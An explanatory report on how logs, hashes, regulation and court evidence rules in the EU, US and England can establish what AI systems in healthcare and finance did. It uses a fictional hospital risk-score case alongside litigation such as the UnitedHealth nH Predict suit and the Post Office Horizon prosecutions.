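# Verifiable evidence of how AI systems behave in healthcare, finance, defence and critical infrastructure

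## What evidence of an AI system's behaviour has to show

Verifiable evidence of an AI system's behaviour lets an outsider check what the system did, and whether it worked as claimed, without having to trust the organisation that runs it. Such evidence is needed wherever AI systems contribute to serious decisions, such as ranking hospital patients by risk, pricing a loan, selecting a military target or balancing supply and demand on a power grid. When one of these decisions goes wrong, investigators usually start with the log, a list of events that the system writes automatically as it runs. But the organisation under suspicion normally keeps the log, and the log seldom contains everything needed to settle a dispute. Other kinds of evidence can fill some of the gaps, including records that show whether they were later altered, proof of which model ran, re-runs of old cases, tests of what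 drove a decision, and measurements over thousands of cases.

The operator is the organisation that uses the AI system in its work. The supplier builds or hosts the system, or the model inside it. The affected person may be a patient or a borrower, or the family after a death. A regulator supervises operators or suppliers and can act before anyone complains, while a court decides a particular claim. Both depend on examiners to check the operator's evidence. These may be a regulator's own inspectors, court-appointed experts or independent auditors. The European Union's AI Act calls the organisation using the system the "deployer" and the one supplying it the "provider", and uses "operator" to cover both, along with importers and distributors. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, contains these definitions.

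These parties know different things. A hospital knows its patients and their outcomes but may know little about how the supplier trained the model, and the reverse is true of the supplier. The affected person typically knows the least, despite having the strongest reason to ask. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text) as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

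### A death below the threshold

The hospital, patient and figures in this example are fictional. The hospital runs an open-weight language model on its own servers. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. "Open-weight" means that the model's maker has published the weights for anyone to download. This model has 7 billion weights, which take up two bytes each, so the file is about 14 gigabytes.

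When a patient arrives, the model reads the admission note and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. It produces the score in a single pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning. The system produces 200,000 scores a year and alerts the ward whenever a score is 0.40 or above. One patient scored 0.31, so the ward received no alert, and the patient died.

For that patient the hospital's log holds five items: the time, the patient's number, a label for the model version, the score of 0.31, and a mark showing that no alert went out. A dispute over the death would raise these questions:

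1. What went into the system, and what came out?
2. Which model ran, and with what settings?
3. Why did this input lead to this output?
4. How well does the system do over many cases?
5. What did people do with the output?
6. What did the organisation know about the system's faults, and when?

The log records the score but not the note. Staff can correct or extend the note in the patient-record system for days afterwards, so the current text may differ from what the model received. The software may also have cut off the end of a long note. Unless the hospital saved the exact input, nobody can tell whether the model received the warning signs and scored them low, or never received them.

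The version label names one particular state of a model, but an engineer can replace the model file without changing the label. A hash partly solves this problem. It is a short string of characters that a standard calculation derives from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a different one. If the log held a hash of the weights, an examiner could compute the hash of the file that the hospital hands over and compare the two. A match would show that this is the file identified in the log, but not that it produced the score.

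The weights alone do not determine the output either. The same weights can give a different score if someone rewrites the prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each note), and the 0.40 threshold is set in ordinary software outside the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a comparable case at a fictional bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was live in that channel at the time, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, how the bank had set its rollout switches, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments. Its scenarios are invented, so they are better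 evidence of what reviewers would need than of how often they fail to find it.

Explaining why the score was 0.31 is harder still. The system computes it through billions of multiplications. The log records none of them, and even a complete record would not give a doctor or judge a usable reason. Some affected people have a legal right to an explanation under the AI Act.

Nobody can tell from the log whether the dead patient's score of 0.31 was a mistake. If the hospital intends the score to be the probability that a patient will deteriorate, about 31 of every 100 patients who score 0.31 should deteriorate, so patients below the alert threshold will regularly have bad outcomes even when the system works as designed. If 60 of every 100 deteriorate instead, the system badly understates the risk. The dead patient's log entry would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires outcomes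 for many patients, and the log contains 200,000 scores a year but no outcomes.

The log also ends at the alert, so it doesn't record whether a doctor looked at the score or whether ward staff had come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Ojewale and colleagues describe the same gap in a second scenario, where a fictional health system finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups among patients whose doctors had used an AI assistant to draft visit notes. To judge whether the assistant contributed, the safety team needs to know how often clinicians accepted its suggestions with minimal edits.

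What the hospital knew is harder still to establish. Someone set the alert threshold at 0.40. A threshold of 0.30 would have produced an alert for this patient, but also more false alarms for others. To find out whether anybody weighed that trade-off, tested it or received complaints about it, a reviewer would need minutes, test reports and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations record approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside the technical events, so that a reviewer can find out who authorised a change as well as what changed.

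### Three weaknesses of logs

A log becomes evidence when someone who does not trust its keeper can use it to decide whether a claim is true. That person has to be able to confirm that no entries have been changed or are missing, and the entries have to be relevant to the claim. Ordinary logs can fail all three requirements.

The most familiar problem is that logs can be altered. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) lists the defects of conventional logs as evidence: people can modify or delete entries without detection, the order of events is open to doubt, and the party whose conduct is in question usually has sole control of the logs. The document is one person's draft with no official standing, submitted for discussion to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but the defects it lists are real. At the example hospital,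 a database administrator could change the version label on the dead patient's entry in seconds, and a careless migration to a new server could change it by accident. The altered log would look the same as an intact one. This also harms an honest hospital, because it cannot prove that its log is intact.

Protecting each entry does not prevent omissions, because an operator can delete the unfavourable entries and leave the rest authentic. As Kamimura points out, an auditor then cannot tell a period in which nothing happened from one whose entries someone removed. If 40 of the hospital's 200,000 yearly entries disappeared, the total would fall by 0.02 per cent, too little for anyone to notice from the total alone. Some events may also never enter the log. If a server fault left a night's admissions without scores, a log that lists only completed scores would contain no trace of those patients.

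Irrelevance is the weakness in a log that better security cannot fix. Engineers mostly choose what to log in order to keep a system running, so a log can be complete and unaltered without containing the evidence someone needs. Kamimura's own proposal, which aims to make alteration and omission detectable, expressly excludes whether a model is correct or fair. Adding fields helps up to a point. An operator can keep a decision record, meaning everything saved about one decision: the input, the model version, the settings, the output and the human action that followed. For the patient who died, this record would show the input and output, much of the information needed to identify the model, and some of what staff did. It would not show why the score was low, whether scores near 0.31 are generally too low, or what the hospital's managers had been told.

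### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets minimum legal requirements for the logs of systems it classes as high-risk. These systems fall into two main groups. The first is stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second is AI systems built into products, such as medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover.

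*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the supplier to monitor it after sale, and help the operator to monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by features such as their faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

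No such list exists for a hospital risk score. The appliedAI Institute likewise finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the example hospital could argue that its five items meet that test. Kamimura counts tamper-evident storage, which makes later alteration detectable, and the logging of human overrides among the article's requirements, but neither appears in the text of Article 12.

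Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires suppliers ("providers" in the Act) to keep a system's automatic logs, and Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of operators ("deployers"). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Lawsuits over a death can begin much later than that, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months might have none left to show. Both duties also apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The example hospital runs its model on its own servers, so it controls all its logs. If a hospital instead sent its notes to a supplier's cloud service, the hospital and the supplier would each have to keep the logs of their own side of the exchange. If the example hospital built the scoring system itself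 around the downloaded model and put it into service under its own name, it would count as both provider and deployer. The model's open licence would not exempt a high-risk system from these duties.

Article 26 also requires an operator that has identified a serious incident to inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. Serious incidents include any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death. The log cannot show whether the score of 0.31 led to this patient's death, so the hospital may be unable to tell from its own records whether it has to report it. Authorities can examine more than logs, including source code in some cases.

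None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting dates to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law firm Cooley says these are delays of 16 and 12 months, and that the longer one is mainly because technical standards were not ready. The example hospital's score would probably count as medical-device software and so fall under the 2028 date.

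Even then, the logging rules might apply to it only in part. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19. The high-risk rules also don't apply to systems already in use before the starting date unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital that installed its model in 2026 and made no significant design changes could use it for years without any logging duty under the Act.

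Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, this is because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. A system that its supplier markets for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, but an army's use of it does not. The Act therefore does not require logs for a military AI system that helps to select targets.

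## How courts obtain and test evidence from AI systems

The AI Act requires organisations to keep logs, mainly for their own use and for the authorities. A family suing over a death must obtain evidence through the ordinary rules of litigation, most of which lawmakers wrote without AI in mind. Somebody must have kept the evidence, the other side must hand it over, and whoever relies on it must satisfy the court that it is genuine and, in some cases, reliable.

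Whether an AI system's reliability matters depends on what a party is using the evidence to prove. If the family of the patient who scored 0.31 uses the hospital's log entry to prove that the system raised no alert, the court needs to know only that the entry is genuine. But if the hospital uses the same entry to prove that the patient was at low risk, it is relying on the score as it would on a doctor's opinion, and the family can fairly challenge the score's reliability.

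### Keeping the evidence

In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins once a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. Lawyers normally respond by telling staff to stop deleting emails and documents. At the example hospital, that instruction would miss most of the relevant evidence. Its engineers would also have to keep the 14-gigabyte weights file, the prompt, the code that applies the 0.40 threshold and any code that shortens long notes. None of this is expensive to store, but engineers routinely replace such files, and installing an improved model over the old one may destroy the only copy of the version that scored the patient.

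A hospital that uses a supplier's cloud service may be unable to preserve the AI model itself. It can save its inputs and the model's outputs, and ask the supplier to keep the version it used. A family suing the hospital can demand the supplier's records with a subpoena, a compulsory request to someone outside the lawsuit, but only if it identifies the supplier before the supplier retires that version.

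### Disclosure under the EU's Product Liability Directive

In many EU countries a claimant has little power to make an opponent hand over internal documents. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, strengthens that power for claims over defective products, which expressly include software. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that anybody was careless.

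Under Article 9, a claimant must first present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The court must then require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. Plausibility has to be a lower standard than probability because the claimant has not yet seen the documents. The dead patient's family might meet it with the admission note, the score and a doctor's opinion that the note contained obvious warning signs. A defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs that evidence to answer the claim.

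The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. A request for the system's validation results would probably pass that test more easily than a request for all its training data. The court can also require the defendant to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to one of the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), disclosure can include new documents that the defendant compiles from evidence it already has. A supplier could therefore struggle to satisfy the court by handing over 200,000 raw log entries without a key to their codes.

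Under Article 9, a court can order a defendant to disclose trade secrets. When deciding what is proportionate, it weighs the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, in keeping information confidential. It can also protect a trade secret, or information the defendant says is one, during the case and afterwards, for example by letting only named lawyers and experts see a document.

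Article 10 then eases the burden of proof through several presumptions, any of which the defendant may rebut. The Directive does not specify what evidence would be enough, so the last column gives illustrative examples.

| What the court finds | What it presumes | How a defendant might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective | Independent tests showing that the product was safe |
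| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | Evidence that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product was defective | Evidence that the apparent malfunction came from something outside the product |
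| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Medical evidence that the patient would have died anyway |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving defect or causation, and the point is likely | Defect, causation or both | Evidence that the system performed well on similar patients, or that another cause explains the death |

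The presumption for excessive difficulty is the one most clearly suited to AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and they also mention cases where claimants would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but they need not prove the difficulty or describe the system's particular characteristics.

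The family must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. One low score for a patient who later died does not show this, but results for many patients might. If the disclosed records showed that 60 of every 100 patients who scored 0.31 later deteriorated, the family could argue that a defect was likely without explaining how the model calculated the score.

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by themselves, so a borrower whom an AI system overcharged could not use it. Claimants can use it against manufacturers, and in some cases importers, distributors and others in the supply chain, but not against operators as such. If a hospital bought its scoring system, the family could use Articles 9 and 10 against the manufacturer, but its claim against the hospital would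 depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would also have helped claimants get evidence from operators of high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The example hospital is more exposed to liability if it built the system itself, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. The hospital could not easily shift liability to the model's maker either, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into its own product can be liable for defects the software introduces.

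The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the Directive into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products and contains no comparable rules on disclosure. A system that the hospital installed earlier in 2026 would therefore fall under the old law at first. According to the recitals, a product that is substantially modified by a software update, or by an AI system's continued learning, counts as new from the date of the change. Retraining the model in 2027 could bring the hospital's system under the new rules.

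### Disclosure and trade secrets in American courts

American claimants start with broader rights to evidence. In a federal civil case, each side can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Relevance depends on which claims survive the early stages.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action that began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with US government funding, mostly for older people. UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient would need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer relied on these estimates to end payments for nursing care against doctors' advice, and that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes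 coverage decisions.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. The insurer had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends heavily on whether those staff or an AI system made them.

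The plaintiffs therefore do not need to establish how nH Predict calculates its estimates to prove this part of their case. They need staff instructions, records of how often employees departed from an estimate, and any targets that discouraged them from doing so. The complaint alleges that managers expected employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. A manager's email might settle whether they did, but a record of the model's calculations would not show it.

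Companies often resist requests for information about their software by claiming that the information is a trade secret. In federal civil cases, that claim does not automatically defeat the request. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a judge order that a trade secret stay private or that the company reveal it "only in a specified way". The usual compromise is a protective order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it.

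In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case, a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. The order also covered related documents, and the material was placed under a protective order. The court reasoned that the defendant needed it to challenge the program's reliability. TrueAllele's maker had offered the defence an inspection of the code on restrictive terms and argued that reading its roughly 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years.

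Source code would be less useful in the case against the example hospital. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and much of the system's behaviour comes from its weights, which no expert can understand just by reading them. The family's expert would learn more by running the system on altered versions of the note and by examining its results for other patients. Disclosing those results would raise concerns about patient privacy, which a protective order can also address.

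A public body that relies on secret software can find itself unable to defend its decisions in court. One school district rated its teachers using a vendor's confidential calculations, so the teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, though he did not order the vendor to disclose the calculations. A public hospital or benefits agency that agrees to a supplier's confidentiality terms takes a similar risk.

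### Proving that a record is genuine

Once the family has the hospital's log, someone has to show that it is genuine, a step American lawyers call authentication. The standard is low, and is met if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine.

Rule 902(13) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* lets a party authenticate a record with a written certificate instead of live testimony. The record must come from an electronic process or system "that produces an accurate result", a qualified person must certify this in the required form, and the other side must receive notice. According to the article *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, the rule borrows the certificate from an older procedure for business records. At the example hospital, the database administrator could sign a statement describing how the system writes its log, and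 would not need to come to court unless the family disputed it. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of electronic data, which experts usually verify by comparing the copy's hash with the original's.

The phrase "accurate result" is hard to apply to an AI system. The administrator can certify that the log contains the model's score, but has no basis for certifying that 0.31 was the patient's true risk. Judges have already had trouble with the phrase in simpler cases. A *Texas Law Review* essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 on that rule, from which 902(13) takes the phrase. Several courts had confused whether a record was genuine with whether its contents were reliable. A Mississippi court, for instance, rejected certificates for data on a delivery truck's movements because they did not address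 the system's accuracy. Nineteen opinions is a small sample, and disputes that never reach a written opinion may differ.

A certificate also comes from someone who knows the system and often works for the party offering the record. If the administrator had deleted 40 entries before signing, the certificate would not show it. The family would need other evidence of the missing entries, such as admission records for patients who had no score.

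Even a truthful certificate establishes only that the evidence is authentic. The official note to Rule 902(13) says that certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) repeats the point for AI. Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts changes to these rules.

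### Proving that an output is reliable

*Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, as amended in 2023, sets the test of reliability for expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods. The opinion must also reflect "a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the case. The reporter who drafts the rules committee's proposals explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that some courts had been leaving defects in reliability for the jury to weigh. The amendment makes clear that the judge must deal with them first.

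An expert who relies on an AI system has to justify that reliance under Rule 702. If a hospital called a doctor to testify that a patient was at low risk because a model gave a score of 0.31, the patient's family could ask how well the model had performed on similar patients. It is unclear whether the rule also applies to a printout of the score from a ward clerk who knows nothing about the model, because the clerk is not offering an expert opinion.

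The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. If a human witness would have to satisfy Rule 702 to present the same conclusion, the machine's output would have to meet that rule's requirements too. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments".

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Furman's report counts 3 that supported the rule without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony and should face the same test. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, supported the rule's aim but objected that "machine-generated"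 covered technologies that are not AI, and that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

Critics were particularly worried that a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to stop using experts. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's answer is partly persuasive, since a rule that adds a test can hardly make admission easier than having no clear test. But it does not settle whether litigants would read the new rule as permission to try offering AI evidence without an expert.

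The committee redrafted the proposal at its meeting on 7 May 2026. The new text refers to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though "in exceptional circumstances" a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

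The explanatory note with the redraft lists what judges should look at, and much of it is evidence that an operator or supplier would have to prepare long before any lawsuit:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
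- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

When nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to exclude the output in most cases. They may still admit it if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and uses validation studies to show a low error rate. The example hospital could not explain the score of 0.31 step by step, so whether a court admitted the score would depend on error measurements that the hospital may never have made.

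The committee did not send the redraft out for the further public comment it would need. Its members disagreed more about whether courts have a problem to solve than about the wording. The Justice Department, which would prefer to have no Rule 707, told the May meeting that AI evidence had not yet appeared in court without an expert, and that judges could already require an expert where they needed one. A federal public defender answered that defenders were seeing such evidence now. She gave the example of software that copies the contents of a phone. She said a plain copy may need no expert, but that this changes when an AI tool searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships between people.

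The defender's account is first-hand, but neither side said how many cases there were. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The delay can show this only if judges and lawyers notice when AI output reaches a jury untested, and a defendant without their own expert may not notice.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it was true. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to what AI systems say, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which AI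 statements to admit.

The committee sees hearsay as a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach has the advantage of giving judges a familiar framework. But some hearsay exceptions depend on an organisation making its records routinely, and it can produce badly calibrated risk scores as routinely as good ones. If courts applied the business-records exception to such scores without looking closely at their trustworthiness, the hospital's score of 0.31 might be admitted more easily than under Rule 707.

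The committee put Rule 707 on the agenda for October 2026 in Boston, along with a draft rule on deepfakes. LCJ, which speaks for corporate defendants, describes the October symposium in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* as an inquiry into whether the two rules are necessary and how to write them. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. No version of Rule 707 is in force, and the *Texas Law Review* essay says December 2029 is the earliest one could take effect. Until then, individual judges decide how to treat AI output offered without an expert.

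### England's presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. The older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were working correctly then applied to computers too.

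The presumption that a computer was working properly saves time when nobody has a serious reason to doubt it. But the person who needs to challenge the computer often can't get the evidence to do so. The Post Office prosecutions showed the harm this can cause. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, reported false shortfalls at branches across the country. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who ran those branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office.

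A sub-postmaster could say that the money had never been missing, but could see only the branch's own view of the system. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the records of known faults. In many cases the Post Office neither obtained nor disclosed the transaction data. The presumption let prosecutors start with Horizon's figures as proof, so defendants had to find the bugs themselves. It did not cause the convictions alone, because prosecutors had a separate duty to investigate and to disclose material that might help the defence.

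The turning point was a civil case in which sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates obtained Fujitsu's internal records of errors. These showed how the system had failed elsewhere, which no single branch's accounts could show. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

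In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software, as distinct from material that a device merely stores, such as text messages. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed that anyone relying on a computer's output should first disclose the computer's known errors and the records of how its owner managed them, which would put the initial burden on the party able to meet it.

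The presumption that a computer was working correctly is harder to apply to AI. Horizon's bugs made it do sums wrongly, whereas a risk model can run exactly as its engineers intended and still underestimate a patient's risk. Read narrowly, the presumption would support the claim that the hospital's software calculated 0.31 from the note it received, but it should not support the claim that the patient had a 31 per cent chance of deteriorating, because that is what is in dispute.

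### When the evidence is missing

American judges respond to lost electronic evidence under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e). The rule applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information it should have kept, and nobody can restore or replace that information. Experts can sometimes recover missing data, as the plaintiffs' expert did in a fatal crash case after Tesla said it could not find the data. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.

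The most severe penalties require proof that the party that lost the evidence intended to deprive its opponent of it. With that proof, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the missing information was unfavourable to that party, or may decide the case against it. If a hospital engineer overwrote the old model by mistake, the family would probably not get such an instruction, even though its expert could no longer test the version at issue.

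The Product Liability Directive does not mention intent. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, the court presumes that its product was defective, whatever the reason for the failure. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a manufacturer may argue that it cannot disclose a file it no longer has.

Neither rule helps much when the evidence was never created. If the hospital never saved the text that its model received, there is nothing to preserve under Rule 37(e) or disclose under Article 9. However, according to the Directive's recitals, the presumption for breaches of mandatory safety requirements can apply to a product that lacks logging functions required by EU or national law. For AI systems, the obvious source of such a requirement will be Article 12 of the AI Act, once that article takes effect.

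## What regulators of healthcare and finance can require

Regulators can ask for evidence without waiting for a lawsuit, but only from the organisations their statutes cover. In the United States, the medical-device regulator has extensive powers over companies that make medical software but few over the hospitals that use it. Bank supervisors can see almost any record a bank holds, but they have few rules about which records a bank must create for an AI system.

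### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The example hospital's software gives a score without reasons, so it would probably not qualify for the exemption.

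Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In January 2025, the FDA published a 67-page draft of guidance on how to document and manage AI devices throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Even the final version would not bind manufacturers, and the FDA has placed it on its agenda's "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permit.

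The binding duties come from general rules for all medical devices. A manufacturer must keep records of design, testing and complaints for the device's expected lifetime or two years, whichever is longer. FDA inspectors can examine and copy these records without waiting for an incident. Since February 2026 they can also read internal audits and management reviews, which they largely could not see under the previous rules. These documents may show what a company knew about a fault. If a manufacturer refuses an inspection, the law treats its devices as "adulterated", which makes selling them illegal and allows the FDA to ask a court to seize them.

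Suppliers retrain AI models, and a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the FDA. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without applying again, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory specialists, noted that the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance added a section on version control.

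Such a plan is useful evidence because the manufacturer sets the test before it knows the result. Suppose a plan let the manufacturer release a retrained risk model only if the model flagged at least 85% of deteriorating patients in a fixed set of past cases. An examiner could compare the test report with that figure. But the plan would not show which version of the model a particular hospital was running when a patient died.

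Regulators have less evidence of how devices perform after they are sold. The FDA can order surveillance of certain higher-risk devices, or make a follow-up study a condition of approval, but most manufacturers have no general duty to measure a model's accuracy in the hospitals that use it. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

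For most devices, the FDA depends on reports of individual incidents. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer, and does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

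These duties start only when somebody suspects that the device contributed to harm. If the dead patient's hospital had bought its scoring system, the duties would have started only if staff had linked the death to a missing alert.

The FDA publishes incident reports in a database called MAUDE, which researchers have found to be a poor source of information on AI. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They found that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them, while another 148, about a third of the total, contained too little information to tell.

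David Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 events involving devices that use machine learning. Only about 7 per cent arose from how people used the device, but these were roughly four times as likely to have harmed someone as events arising from the device itself. The ratio is uncertain because there were so few cases, but it suggests that a record of what the software did will often omit the most important information, which is how people used the device.

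Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device incidents, on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing the devices' safety. Incident reports work for a device that breaks, but a model can lose accuracy gradually as a hospital's patients or equipment change, with no single event to report. MAUDE also has no figures on how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

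When a hospital buys a system, the manufacturer must keep the design files, test results and complaints. The hospital must keep its own incident files for two years and, under Medicare's rules, its medical records for at least five. No FDA rule requires the hospital to keep the exact text the model received, the model version that scored it, or a comparison of scores with outcomes. If a hospital builds its own system, there may be nobody who holds the design files, test results and complaints, because the FDA has seldom pursued hospitals as manufacturers of software they write for their own use.

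### Decisions about insurance cover

Software that helps an insurer decide whether to pay for treatment mostly falls outside the FDA's rules, because Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a device. States have begun to regulate it. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed clinician to decide that care is not medically necessary, and lets state regulators inspect the AI tool that a health insurer uses in such reviews.

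Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, began its own experiment in January 2026, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired six technology companies, each covering one state, to review requests for 13 types of treatment. A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Under CMS's request for applications, software may approve a request by itself, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

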